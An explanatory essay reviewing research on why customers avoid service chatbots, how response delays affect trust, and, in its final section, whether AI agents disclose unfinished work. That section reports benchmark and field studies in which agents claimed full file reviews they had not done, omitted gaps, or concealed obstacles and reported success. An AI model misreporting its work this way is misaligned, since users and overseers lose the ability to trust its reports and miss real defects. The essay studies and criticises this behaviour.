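A driverless car has to wait for whoever answers, but a customer can often avoid the machine from the start. At Taobao, Alibaba decided which chats began with its AI agent, so that experiment could not show how many customers would have chosen a person instead. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, gave people this choice and made them live through some of the results. A journal has since published the study as *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*

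The researchers began by surveying 400 Americans in 2022 and 2023 about a recent contact with customer service. At least three-quarters of chatbot users got through in under a minute, compared with a third or fewer of those who used a live agent (a person who answers by phone or chat). But chatbots resolved only 34–42% of requests, while live agents resolved 79–87%. A customer in a hurry therefore has to weigh the chatbot's faster start against the risk of having to wait for a live agent anyway.

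### The two options and their average times

In the experiments, option A was to wait in line for a live agent, who always solved the problem. Option B was to start at once with a bot that solved it with probability p. If the bot failed, the participant joined a line for an agent. The average times are

A = line + service

B = bot + (1 − p) × (line + service)

In the version with short waits, each stage normally took 20 seconds, so A took 40 seconds. B averages 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40 seconds when p is 0.5, the same as A. It averages 30 seconds when p is 0.75 and 50 seconds when p is 0.25.

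Each participant made 33 choices in three sets of 11. One set varied the bot's success rate from 25% to 75%, another varied the time spent with the bot from 30 seconds to 10, and the third varied the wait in line after the bot failed from 40 seconds to none. In each set, option A was faster on average in five choices, option B in five, and the two were equal in one. Some participants faced the same choices with all the times doubled.

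A computer then picked one choice from each set at random, and the participant had to sit through it in real time before being paid. Payment was fixed, so a participant's only reward for choosing well was finishing sooner.

### How often people gave up the faster option

Someone who always took the faster option, and tossed a coin when the two were tied, would choose the bot an average of 5.5 times out of 11. Someone who didn't care about a few seconds and picked at random would average the same, so indifference to time alone cannot explain a lower average.

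In every version of the first experiment, participants chose the bot less often than they would have if only time mattered. When the bot was faster on average, that would have meant everyone choosing it, but the actual share was 10 to 70 percentage points lower, depending on the choice and the version. At the lowest, only about 30% chose the bot.

More people chose the bot when it was more reliable or quicker, or when the line after it failed was shorter. Doubling all the times reduced the bot's share by 4.4 percentage points on average.

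These results come from 597 of the 771 people recruited. Kagan and colleagues left out those who misunderstood the instructions or chose inconsistently, so the remaining participants were probably more careful than ordinary customers.

### Transfers, uncertainty and dislike of bots

Kagan and colleagues use the term *gatekeeper aversion* for this reluctance to start with a stage that may transfer you. To find out what causes it, they randomly assigned participants to three versions of the choices.

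| Version | Option B | Labels | Reasons to avoid B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Always has both stages | None | Transfer |
| Uncertain | May end after the first stage | None | Transfer, uncertainty |
| Labelled | May end after the first stage | "Chatbot" and "Live Agent" | Transfer, uncertainty, dislike of bots |

In the certain version, participants chose B an average of 4.47 times out of 11 when waits were short and 4.32 times when they were long. Both averages are about one choice below the benchmark, although participants knew exactly how long each option would take and nothing on the screen mentioned a bot. The most likely reason is that they disliked being passed from one stage to another.

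The odds that a participant would choose B were about eight times as high when the outcome was certain as when it was uncertain. Someone who chose B half the time when the outcome was uncertain would therefore choose it almost 90% of the time when it was certain.

This comparison has two flaws that work in opposite directions. B transferred everyone in the certain version but only about half in the uncertain one. People who dislike transfers should have found the uncertain version more attractive, so the comparison may underestimate their dislike of uncertainty. But the uncertain version also required harder arithmetic, because participants had to allow for the chance of failure as well as add up the stages. Some may have avoided B because they could not easily tell that it was faster.

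The labels made no detectable difference when waits were short. When waits were long, they cut the odds of choosing the bot by about two-thirds. Across the choices, the labels lowered the bot's share by 0 to 10 percentage points.

Kagan and colleagues also ran two preliminary tests in which the bot and the person performed equally well. In one, 57 of 113 people chose the bot. In the other, both options had the same two stages and the same failure rate, and 51 of 100 people chose the one that started with a bot. The researchers conclude that dislike of algorithms makes people more reluctant to risk a transfer when more time is at stake, but does not by itself put them off chatbots. They suggest that people have come to associate chatbots with being transferred.

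The evidence for this amplifying effect is weak. The result for long waits only just reached statistical significance, and the difference between the estimates for short and long waits could be due to chance. A test with 100 people also has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so the preliminary tests could have missed a modest dislike of bots.

A third experiment, with 177 new participants and only short waits, did find a dislike of bots. In one version, research assistants played the live agent in a real chat, and the share choosing the bot was 7 points lower than when participants saw only labels and pictures. In another, participants held down a button while the agent served them but pressed a series of keys for the bot. The share choosing the bot was 10 points lower, though participants may have found holding a button easier. Dislike of bots therefore probably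 does not depend on long waits, but labels on a screen may be too weak to bring it out when only a few seconds are at stake.

Either way, the two-stage process seems to be a larger obstacle than the bot itself, because most of the shortfall appeared even when nobody mentioned a bot. Giving the chatbot a friendlier name or a human face would not remove that obstacle.

### The expected handoff delay

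Waiting in line after a bot failure is a handoff delay that customers can anticipate. To estimate how much this delay matters, Kagan and colleagues fitted a model to the choices, with separate weights for each second spent in line, with the agent, or with the bot. A second spent after a bot failure counted about 1.23 times as much as the same kind of second in option A.

The table applies their estimates to a labelled bot that succeeds half the time and reports when it has no solution. Every other stage takes 20 seconds, so option A always takes 40 seconds. The shares are model predictions, not counts of participants.

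| Handoff delay after a bot failure | Average time if the customer starts with the bot | Predicted share who choose the bot |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 50 seconds | 6% |
| 20 seconds | 40 seconds | 26% |
| 10 seconds | 35 seconds | 45% |
| None | 30 seconds | 65% |

When neither option is faster than the other, only about a quarter of customers would choose the bot. The delay would have to fall to between 7 and 8 seconds for half to choose it.

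In the last row, there is no handoff delay, so the bot route takes 20 seconds if the bot succeeds and 40 if it fails, while option A always takes 40. Starting with the bot can save time and never takes longer, yet the model predicts that about a third of people would still choose the agent. Some participants may have disliked the transfer itself, and others may not have noticed that starting with the bot could not make them wait longer.

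### Who pays for a priority queue

A company can shorten the handoff delay by letting customers the bot couldn't help go ahead of others in line. Unless it adds staff, everyone else waits longer.

In the earlier queue, one employee can clear 12 cases an hour, 9 customers arrive each hour, and the average wait is 15 minutes. Suppose that three of those nine customers come from the chatbot and go ahead of everyone else who is waiting. Standard queueing formulas give those three an average wait of 5 minutes. The six who went straight to a person wait an average of 20 minutes instead of 15. The overall average is still 15 minutes, since priority only moves waiting time from some customers to others.

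Kagan and colleagues modelled a milder priority, in which customers transferred from the bot wait 90% as long as those who chose an agent directly. If the two groups are the same size and the average wait is 100 seconds, transferred customers wait about 95 seconds and the others about 105. Few people would notice the difference, but the customers who wait longer may include those who find chatbots hard to use and those who correctly expect that the bot can't solve their problem.

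Customers could also abuse strict priority. In the 12-an-hour queue, a customer could type nonsense to the bot until it transferred them, and reach a person 15 minutes sooner. If everyone did this, nobody would have priority and the company would have added a pointless step to every call.

A fairer design would give customers a place in the line as soon as they start talking to the bot. When every stage takes 20 seconds, a customer reaches the front just as the bot fails, so the times match those in the last row of the table. Customers who chose a person keep their place, because the company still serves people in the order they arrived. Customers whose problems the bot solves leave the line, which shortens it for everyone behind them.

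### Average waits and an honest bot

Kagan and colleagues tested two cheaper remedies in a second experiment with 427 new participants. They compared these participants with the first experiment's group that had seen the labels, so differences in who signed up for each experiment could explain some of the results.

The first remedy was to show the average total time for each option next to the choice. With long waits, this raised the bot's share by up to 20 percentage points. With short waits, the increase was at most 5 points, which chance could explain. The benefit suggests that people had been avoiding the bot partly because they could not easily work out the average themselves.

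The second remedy was a bot that admitted when it had no solution, rather than always proposing one, right or wrong. When waits were short and the bot was the faster option, the share choosing it was 5 to 10 percentage points higher if it was honest. With long waits, honesty made no clear difference. Kagan and colleagues suggest that people pay attention to how the bot behaves when little time is at stake, but concentrate on the waits when more time is at stake.

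The experiment probably understates the value of honesty, because a false solution took no longer than an admission of failure. In practice, a customer may spend ten minutes resetting a router on a chatbot's advice before discovering that the fault lies elsewhere. A chatbot that admitted it couldn't solve the problem would save the customer that time, as well as making the company's service more appealing.

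### The modelled saving in staff

If more customers start with a bot, a company needs fewer agents to keep the same average wait. Kagan and colleagues used their model to compare a company that adopts none of the remedies with one that adopts some or all of them.

Priority alone reduced staffing costs by up to 14.7% when the bot solved 40% of requests and by up to 11.5% when it solved 60%. The largest saving was 19.7%, from combining all three remedies when the bot solved half of the requests. Savings were small when the line for an agent was very short, because almost nobody wanted the bot, and when it was very long, because most people chose the bot anyway.

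The 19.7% saving is therefore the best result among the cases they modelled, and a typical company should expect less. The calculation applies preferences measured over waits of seconds to a simple queue with random arrivals at a steady rate. The estimated benefit of honesty is also imprecise, with a standard error about two-thirds as large as the estimate. The abstract of the published version mentions neither the remedies nor the saving. It describes an example in which a company that ignores customers' aversion invests in the wrong mix of technology and staff, which raises its costs.

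The model does include the work that a failed bot creates for agents. If a bot succeeds half the time, about 50 of every 100 customers who start with it still need a person. A manager who bases staffing on how many customers start with the bot would hire too few people.

### From seconds to minutes

When both routes have the same line, starting with the bot is faster on average if

p > bot / (line + service)

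Trying a bot often takes little time compared with waiting in a queue for a person. According to Twilio's *Customer Insights Series*, a report by a company that sells communications software, an ineffective AI agent wastes 81 seconds before it passes the customer to a person. If waiting for a person and talking to them takes 15 minutes, or 900 seconds, an 81-second attempt is worth making when the bot has more than a 9% chance of success. Even the chatbots in the 2022 survey had a success rate more than three times that high.

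On time alone, then, most people facing a long queue should try the bot first. The experiments cannot show whether they would, because doubling the waits made people less willing to choose the bot but also doubled the bot's time. In a real service, a busy day lengthens the queue but not the time the bot takes, which should make the bot more attractive. Lorikeet's *Consumer Attitudes Toward AI Customer Support* (2026), a survey of 1,083 consumers by an AI support company, found that only 7% preferred AI in general, but 44% chose it when the alternative was a 15-minute wait for a person. The choice was hypothetical, so respondents could overstate their patience without having to wait.

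Real customers also have reasons for caution that the participants lacked. The participants knew the bot's exact success rate, the transfer was automatic, and the agent always solved the problem. Customers have to guess the success rate, often from a bad experience with another company's bot, and they may not be transferred at all. In the two waves of the survey, 30% and 14% of chatbot users had to call a different number after the bot failed.

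Customers who are transferred may also have to explain everything again. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, surveyed customers about "warm" transfers, in which the first agent gives the second the relevant information, and "cold" ones, in which the customer arrives with no introduction. Customers preferred warm transfers even when they meant a longer wait. Chatbots usually make cold transfers, so a good handoff package might make customers less likely to avoid chatbots, as well as help the employee who receives the case. The experiments did not vary what the bot passed on.

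These results concern whether people avoid the bot, not whether they trust it. Many participants chose the human agent even though they knew exactly how often the bot would succeed, so advertising a bot's accuracy might not be enough to persuade customers to use it.

Many customers also have no choice. In the two waves of the survey, 73% and 61% of chatbot users reported that the company had not offered them any other option. They can avoid the chatbot only by hanging up, typing "agent" until it transfers them, or going to a competitor, and the experiments allowed none of these.

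### What customers do outside the laboratory

*Voice‐based AI in call center customer service* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a field study of a large telecommunications company, found that avoidance can fade. When the company replaced its automated phone menu with an AI that understood speech, callers' demand for a person rose temporarily, while complaints fell permanently. Both complaints and requests for a person went up when the system failed to recognise what a caller had said. However, callers had already been dealing with a machine, so the study does not show how they would react to losing immediate access to a person.

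The kind of problem also seems to affect the choice. A McGill University marketing researcher writing in Stuff (2025) analysed more than half a million service chats at a large North American retailer and found that customers rarely took questions about shipping or payment to the chatbot. The researcher thinks customers prefer a person for detailed or sensitive matters. But nobody randomly assigned customers to a bot or a person, and the website may have steered some questions to staff.

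A bot's failure can also affect how customers see the person who takes over. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a field experiment with 138 service agents in which customers who came from a failed bot sometimes suspected that a fast-typing human was another bot. If this is common, a model based on waiting times alone will underestimate the harm done by a failed first stage.

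One failure may also put customers off for a long time. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, surveyed 3,566 customers and found that only 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Only 7% had used a chatbot in their latest contact, although 49% were open to using one if it was on offer. Gartner attributes this gap largely to past failures, but part of it must exist because some companies don't offer a chatbot.

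Other surveys from 2026 asked people directly about bypassing bots, and most of the sponsors have something to sell. Twilio's *Why 78% of customers try to bypass your AI agent* reports that more than three-quarters of customers have tried to reach a human instead. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a poll of 1,001 American adults commissioned by Parloa, which sells AI service agents. More than half admitted trying to bypass a chatbot. In a survey of 6,000 people for AnswerConnect's *AI is transforming the customer experience* (2026), 31% said they would hang up if connected to an AI. AnswerConnect sells answering services staffed by people, so it has the opposite interest to Parloa.

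The questions differ too much to compare the percentages, but one result from Twilio's survey resembles the behaviour in the experiments. *Australians shun AI customer service for human help* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Australians spend an average of 101 seconds trying to reach a person, while an AI interaction saves them 63 seconds. They may still be acting sensibly, because only a quarter of them said that AI agents fully resolve their query most or all of the time, and saving 63 seconds doesn't help a customer whose problem remains unsolved.

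## Whether a slow reply lowers trust

Customers may avoid a chatbot because they expect a transfer and a second wait. Once they have asked a question, they may take a pause as a sign of care, difficulty or a fault. Most experiments on this vary the delay and ask people how accurate, useful or trustworthy the reply seems.

### Slow predictions from people and algorithms

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants. In most of them, participants imagined having a job such as university admissions officer and judged predictions from either a colleague or an algorithm called StatCast. They read about the response time instead of waiting through it. The descriptions used phrases such as "immediately" or "after a long pause" or, in the last study, times of about 1–3 seconds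 for fast predictions and 11–13 seconds for slow ones.

The table shows how much better (+) or worse (−) people rated slow predictions than fast ones. The values are standardised differences, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large.

| Study | What the adviser predicted | Slow person | Slow algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Students' success | +0.25 | −0.11 |
| 2 | Product sales | +0.15 | −0.14 |
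| 3 | Product sales | +0.85 | −0.14 |
| 4a | Students' success | +0.67 | No clear effect |
| 4b | Employees' absence | +0.43 | No clear effect |
| 5 | Football results | Not tested | −0.26 |
| 7 | Football results | Not tested | −0.39 |

Some of these published values look too small. Recalculated from the paper's own statistics, the effects for algorithms are about −0.17 in Study 1, −0.20 in Study 2 and −0.42 in Study 5. Even so, the penalty for a slow algorithm is mostly small, and usually smaller than the bonus for a slow person.

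Slowness also affected what people did or expected to do. In Study 6, participants rated themselves 0.42 points more likely, on a seven-point scale, to disregard a slow prediction and consult a colleague. Without information about speed, their answers were close to those for fast predictions, so slowness seems to have put people off more than speed attracted them. In Study 7, participants chose three football predictions and earned five pence for each one that came true. They picked fast predictions 63.5% of the time, although the researchers had assigned the speeds at random, so speed was unrelated to accuracy.

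### Delay as a sign of effort

Efendić and colleagues explain the difference between people and algorithms with the *effort heuristic*, the habit of judging quality by how much work seems to have gone into something. They cite an earlier experiment in which people rated a painting more highly if they believed the artist had spent 18 hours on it instead of four. In Study 3, 81% of participants thought that predicting sales was difficult for a person, and 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm. People therefore see a colleague who takes time over a difficult task as thorough, but give an algorithm no credit for extra effort on a task they think it should find easy.

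Participants thought that slow advisers, whether people or algorithms, had made more effort. Perceived effort accounted for the higher ratings of people's slow predictions. But it had no relationship with the perceived accuracy of algorithms, so it cannot explain why their slow predictions got lower ratings than their fast ones. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may take an algorithm's slowness as a sign of a bug, but they did not test this.

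Two studies tested the role of difficulty by telling participants that the adviser had either nine or ten useful pieces of information or only one or two. When the task was difficult, participants rated slow predictions as more accurate. When it was easy, they rated slow predictions as less accurate in one study and about the same in the other. Overall, slowness raised the perceived accuracy of predictions made by people but not of those made by the algorithm.

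In a supplementary study, participants rated slow predictions from both people and algorithms as more accurate when the adviser had average expertise. The paper's title is therefore too general. A slow algorithm loses trust mainly when people think it should have found the task easy.

### Chatbots that pause on purpose

Some designers delay a chatbot's replies to make it seem more human. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, in *Faster is Not Always Better*, tested a chatbot whose pauses depended on the complexity of the user's message and its own reply. The pauses made the chatbot seem more human and left users more satisfied with the conversation. But Gnewuch and colleagues warn that delays may reduce satisfaction where people expect speed.

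These pauses are short. Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024), in *Explaining the Wait*, use a version of the formula in which each sentence adds

0.2 × ln(C + 0.5) + 0.5 seconds

where C is a score for reading difficulty, roughly a school grade. A sentence with a score of 9 adds about 0.95 seconds, so a reply of four such sentences takes about four seconds. Zhang and colleagues had first tried 50 milliseconds per character, which comes to 15 seconds for a reply of 300 characters. Eight of their ten test users found the delays too long.

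Being satisfied with a chatbot, or finding it humanlike, is also different from trusting it. A customer may enjoy a natural conversation and still doubt what the chatbot says about a refund. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier customer-service studies in which such pauses increased trustworthiness, but also a study in which delayed chatbots were less likeable.

Users' experience with chatbots may explain some of the conflict between these findings. *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2022) concludes that the effect of a delay depends on whether the user has talked to a chatbot before, and argues against using one design for everyone. First-time users are rarer now than in 2018, so results that depend on them may no longer apply to most customers.

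### Waiting for a language model

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people experienced real delays while using GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Each person completed three writing or advice tasks, such as inventing a slogan or improving an email to a friend. The first words of every reply appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the person's group. Participants sent five or six prompts on average, so those in the slowest group waited nearly two minutes in total during a session of about 25 minutes.

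| Rating (1–7) | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughtfulness | 5.76 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| Usefulness | 6.19 | 6.44 | No clear difference from either |
| Trustworthiness | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

People who waited longer thought the replies were more thoughtful but trusted the information no more and no less. The abstract says that 2-second replies seemed less useful than both 9-second and 20-second replies, but only the difference between 2 and 9 seconds was statistically significant.

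The trust result is weaker evidence against Efendić and colleagues' finding than it might seem. Tan and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences of about half a standard deviation, so they could easily have missed a penalty as small as those in most of the prediction studies. Many participants also didn't notice the delay. About a quarter noticed it at 2 seconds, two-thirds at 9 and four-fifths at 20.

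Of the 140 who did notice the delay, 45% said it had little or no effect on them. Another 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, 14% suspected a technical problem, and 7% found it frustrating or disruptive. Some answers fell into more than one group. Concerns about reliability were most common after the longest waits, so people may take a 9-second pause as thinking but suspect a fault after several minutes.

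In *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception*, Lavnikevich (2026) measured belief more directly. Participants saw answers to simple and complex questions after 0.4 or 6 seconds and decided whether to believe each one. In the text version, people tended to believe fast answers to simple questions and slow answers to complex ones, as the difficulty explanation predicts. In the voice version, they tended to believe fast answers in general. The interaction between delay and complexity was not statistically significant in either experiment, but with 36 and 34 participants, both were too small to detect a weak interaction.

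Participants knew that half of the answers were wrong, yet they believed 65% of all answers in the text version and 68% in the voice version. They therefore believed too many answers whether replies were fast or slow, which is a more serious problem than any effect of delay.

### Why the results differ

In most of the prediction studies, each participant saw both fast and slow predictions with the speed stated next to each one, which made speed easy to compare. When Efendić and colleagues looked only at the first prediction each participant saw in those studies, a slow algorithm had no disadvantage, although a slow person still had an advantage. Tan and colleagues kept the delay constant for each participant, so participants had no faster version to compare it with.

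Slow replies can lower trust even when people have no fast ones to compare them with. In Study 5, each participant saw only fast or only slow football predictions. The slow group's ratings were 0.44 points lower on the first prediction and 0.78 points lower on the twelfth. Repeated delays can therefore reduce trust gradually, which an experiment with one short session may miss.

Expectations about the task have probably changed too. People in 2020 expected StatCast to produce a sales forecast at once, as a calculator would. Language model users now often choose between a quick mode and a slower one meant to give better answers, so they have some reason to associate waiting with quality. Improving a letter may also seem harder for a machine than making a statistical forecast.

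People also seem to rely more on speed when they cannot judge the answer. In the football study with bonuses, American participants knew less about the English league than British ones and chose fast predictions more often, 68% of the time compared with 59%. Lavnikevich's additional analyses suggest that delay matters more when it is hard to tell whether an answer is correct. Customers who ask about a contract and patients who ask about a symptom are often in this position.

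### Explanations and visible reasoning

A message on the screen can affect how people interpret a wait. Buell and Norton argued in 2011 that a website's delay can be useful if it signals effort in finding recommendations. To test explanations in a chatbot, Zhang and colleagues showed 194 people videos of a conversation about astronomy. The replies came either almost instantly or after a pause that depended on their length. Some videos also showed a message that the chatbot was searching its knowledge base (for instant replies) or generating an answer with its latest AI model (for delayed ones).

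The explanation increased trust in the instant replies but had no effect on trust in the delayed ones. Perhaps people already assume that a pause means the chatbot is working, but need an explanation for an instant answer. However, the participants were watching a video, so they had no reason to be impatient, and both explanations were false because the researchers had prepared all the answers in advance.

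Many AI systems now display text described as the model's thinking. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), people asked a chatbot for help with a habit or a difficult feeling. Before the reply, some saw a five-second statement about either giving emotional support or relying on expert evidence. Participants described the chatbot as competent and trustworthy when it showed the expert statement, and as unengaging and making little effort when it showed no statement. The researchers used the same instructions to generate the advice in every version, so a short statement improved the chatbot's image without improving its advice.

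More trust can also lead to worse decisions. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants had crucial information that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI in 77.3% of decisions when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning and 81.7% when they saw long reasoning. The experiment did not vary the delay, so it shows only that a company could increase people's trust during a wait by showing the AI's reasoning, even when they should rely on their own knowledge.

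Designers can also use a delay to give people time to think for themselves. Tan and colleagues cite research in which well-designed delays helped people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and made them less likely to over-rely on it. Giving people time to think is a better reason to add a delay than making a machine look thoughtful, but a company would need to check that users spend the time thinking. In Tan and colleagues' own experiment, only five people reported using the wait to plan or reread.

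### Waiting for a person behind the machine

When a case goes to a person, the customer waits for the handoff and then for the person to work on the case. Efendić and colleagues found that slow human predictions seem more accurate, but their finding applies only to the time spent working. A customer may value 15 minutes of careful work on a refund, but has no reason to value 14 minutes in a queue followed by one minute of work. The customer sees only the total wait unless the screen shows queue time and working time separately.

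Crowd-powered chatbots, in which online workers write or choose the replies, are closer to a handoff. Abbas, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Making Time Fly*, report that one such system, Chorus, gave a first answer within 30 seconds in only a quarter of conversations. A related system for blind users took three to six minutes on average, depending on the task.

Abbas and colleagues simulated this kind of system with 930 people and delays of 8, 16 and 32 seconds. They compared ways to fill the wait, including typing dots, a progress bar, short remarks, videos, breathing exercises and small tasks such as labelling images. Short remarks worked best for 8-second delays, breathing exercises and small tasks for 16 seconds, and small tasks for 32 seconds. They measured how long the wait felt and how absorbed people were, so the study does not show whether fillers protect trust. Breathing exercises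 may also be unsuitable for a customer disputing a €100 charge.

In a laboratory study with 28 people, *Tell Me More* (Wintersberger, Klotz and Riener, 2020) compared three versions of an actual handoff from a chatbot to a customer-service representative. One was an ordinary handoff, one filled the time, and one showed the expected wait and the state of the queue. The paper recommends giving customers as much information as possible about the wait, with time-fillers as an optional addition. According to Zhang and colleagues, people who received this information thought the chatbot was more transparent and reliable. Perceived reliability is close to trust, but the sample was small and the study compared messages, not delays of different lengths.

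The information must also be true. The company can check a statement like "You are third in line." "We are reviewing your refund" claims too much if nobody has opened the case, even if it makes the wait more pleasant.

### An experiment on handoff delay

None of these experiments varied the handoff delay and measured trust. Most of them are about how fast a company's machine should reply, and their delays lasted at most 32 seconds. A 15-minute wait for a person is 28 times as long, which gives users time to leave, phone the company or start to suspect that nobody will answer. The finding that a 20-second delay did not reduce trust in a language model cannot be extended to waits that long.

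A company could fill this gap with low-stakes cases its system already passes to people, such as small refunds. It could give randomly chosen customers priority, so that they wait about two minutes while others wait about twenty. It would not delay anyone on purpose. Half of each group would see their place in the queue and the expected wait, and the other half would see only that a person will reply. Reviewers should not know which group a customer is in, so that they treat all cases alike.

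*Understanding User Perceptions of Response Delays in Crowd-Powered Conversational Systems* (2022) is a useful model for a more elaborate study. It had 478 participants and varied the quality of the replies, the delay, the context and the complexity of the task. Varying quality and delay together matters because a company often has to choose between a quick but doubtful answer from an AI system and a slower, better one from a person.

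The company should ask customers about their trust in the AI system and in the staff separately, because a customer might blame the AI system for failing, the staff for being slow, or neither. It should ask after the reply and again a few weeks later. It should also record whether the customer starts with the chatbot next time, to measure avoidance.

An 80% chance, the usual standard, of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two waits would take about 390 customers for each wait, or 780 in total. Testing whether the queue information changes the effect of the delay by the same amount would take about 3,100 in total. The analysis must include customers who give up before anyone answers. If more of them leave during the 20-minute wait, those who remain will be the most patient, and surveying only them could make a long delay look harmless.

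## Whether AI agents say what they left undone

An AI agent may complete only part of a request, and a user who isn't told may assume the whole job is done. Researchers can most easily check what an agent left undone when the job is to read files, because the software records which files the agent opened.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve AI models five such jobs in a test, OverclaimBench. Earlier tests often made the job impossible. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), for example, used 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools, and found that agents would conceal the obstacle and report success. Nothing in OverclaimBench is broken, so an agent could read all the files.

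### How the tool record reveals unopened files

In each job, the agent must write a one-page brief on a folder of files and state how it scoped its review. The researchers planted defects in the files, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off.

| Job | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review of cloud infrastructure | 100 | 1 |
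| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Plan for a software team's next work period | 519 | 3 |

A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. The largest job fills 76% of the smallest window among the eight proprietary models, so lack of room does not explain why they left files unopened. Smyth and colleagues could not rule out that explanation for the four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

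An agent can list the files in a folder without seeing their contents, so the researchers looked for lines of text that occur in only one file. They counted a file as opened if the agent's tools returned at least one of its unique lines. This test is lenient, because a file counts even if the agent saw only one line of it.

Suppose an agent has to check 40 supplier contracts for automatic renewal and opens only 28. When a run left files unopened like this, a language model compared the agent's final report with the list of unopened files and put the report into one of three categories.

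| Category | Invented report |
|---|---|
| Admission | "Three contracts renew automatically. I read 28 of the 40 and did not open the 12 signed before 2022." |
| Omission | "I reviewed your supplier contracts. Three renew automatically." |
| Explicit overclaim | "I read all 40 contracts in full. Three renew automatically." |

Smyth and colleagues call both omissions and explicit overclaims *misleading*, whatever the agent's intent, because both leave the user unaware of the 12 contracts. A report can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true. In one release check, GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". It had, but compiling a file does not show the agent its contents, and the agent had never opened 85 of the modules.

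### Most incomplete reviews looked complete

Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). (The total is 1,140 rather than 1,200 because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs.) Of the 774 reports from those runs, 80.4% were misleading: 52.8% claimed full coverage and 27.5% did not mention the unopened files. The other 19.6% disclosed them.

The table gives results for six of the models. The last three columns are shares of the incomplete runs.

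| Model | Runs with unopened files | Admission | Omission | Explicit overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 35.0% | 13.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |

The misleading share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna across the twelve models. Grok-4.6 and Claude Fable 5 misled users about equally often, but Grok mostly didn't mention the gap, while Fable mostly claimed to have read everything. Counting only explicit false claims would have made Grok seem far more honest than it was.

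In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full after opening only one. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it, so most overclaims don't come from overlooking the last few files.

The language model that classified the reports gave 91.1% of them the same label in all eight repetitions. Most disagreements were about whether a report was an omission or an explicit overclaim, so the total of 80.4% is more reliable than the split between the two.

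These percentages apply to demanding jobs. Smyth and colleagues chose large folders with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison against Anthropic's models. The study used only five jobs, and having agents repeat them does not make them representative of all office work.

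Reports from ordinary programming give a better idea of everyday rates. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. This figure covers every kind of claim about the work, including wrong counts and mistaken explanations of a fault, so it can't be compared directly with the rate of misleading reports in OverclaimBench.

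Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. In 69.3%, the agent had overstated what it had achieved, often after doing real work. One agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests successfully and sent the result to the wrong copy of the project, then reported "Done". Sorting out such a problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time, although half the cases took under six minutes. These figures cover only mistakes that users noticed, and unnoticed ones may do more damage even though no time is spent discussing them.

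### Why an honest report can accompany worse work

The planted defects show what users lose when an agent leaves files unread.

| Report | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 32.4% |
| Omission | 42.0% |
| Explicit overclaim | 58.2% |
| Admission | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file, mainly because they had not read the evidence. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not.

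Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were harder to detect. Because the mix of jobs differs between the rows of the table, the difference between 76.8% and 58.2% cannot be attributed to how the agents reported their work.

Admitting what was left undone can still serve the user better. In the contracts example, the honest report leaves the user with 12 contracts to check, which takes two hours at ten minutes each. If the agent instead claims to have checked every contract, a user who believes it will check none of those 12, while a user who doubts it will have to check all 40, which takes almost seven hours, because they don't know which ones the agent skipped. Even if the honest agent found fewer problems, the user knows where to look for the rest.

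In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 gave a useful report of what it had left undone. It stated that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it named 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap. It found two of the three defects. With this report, the user could have assigned the unread proofs to someone else or decided not to approve the collection yet.

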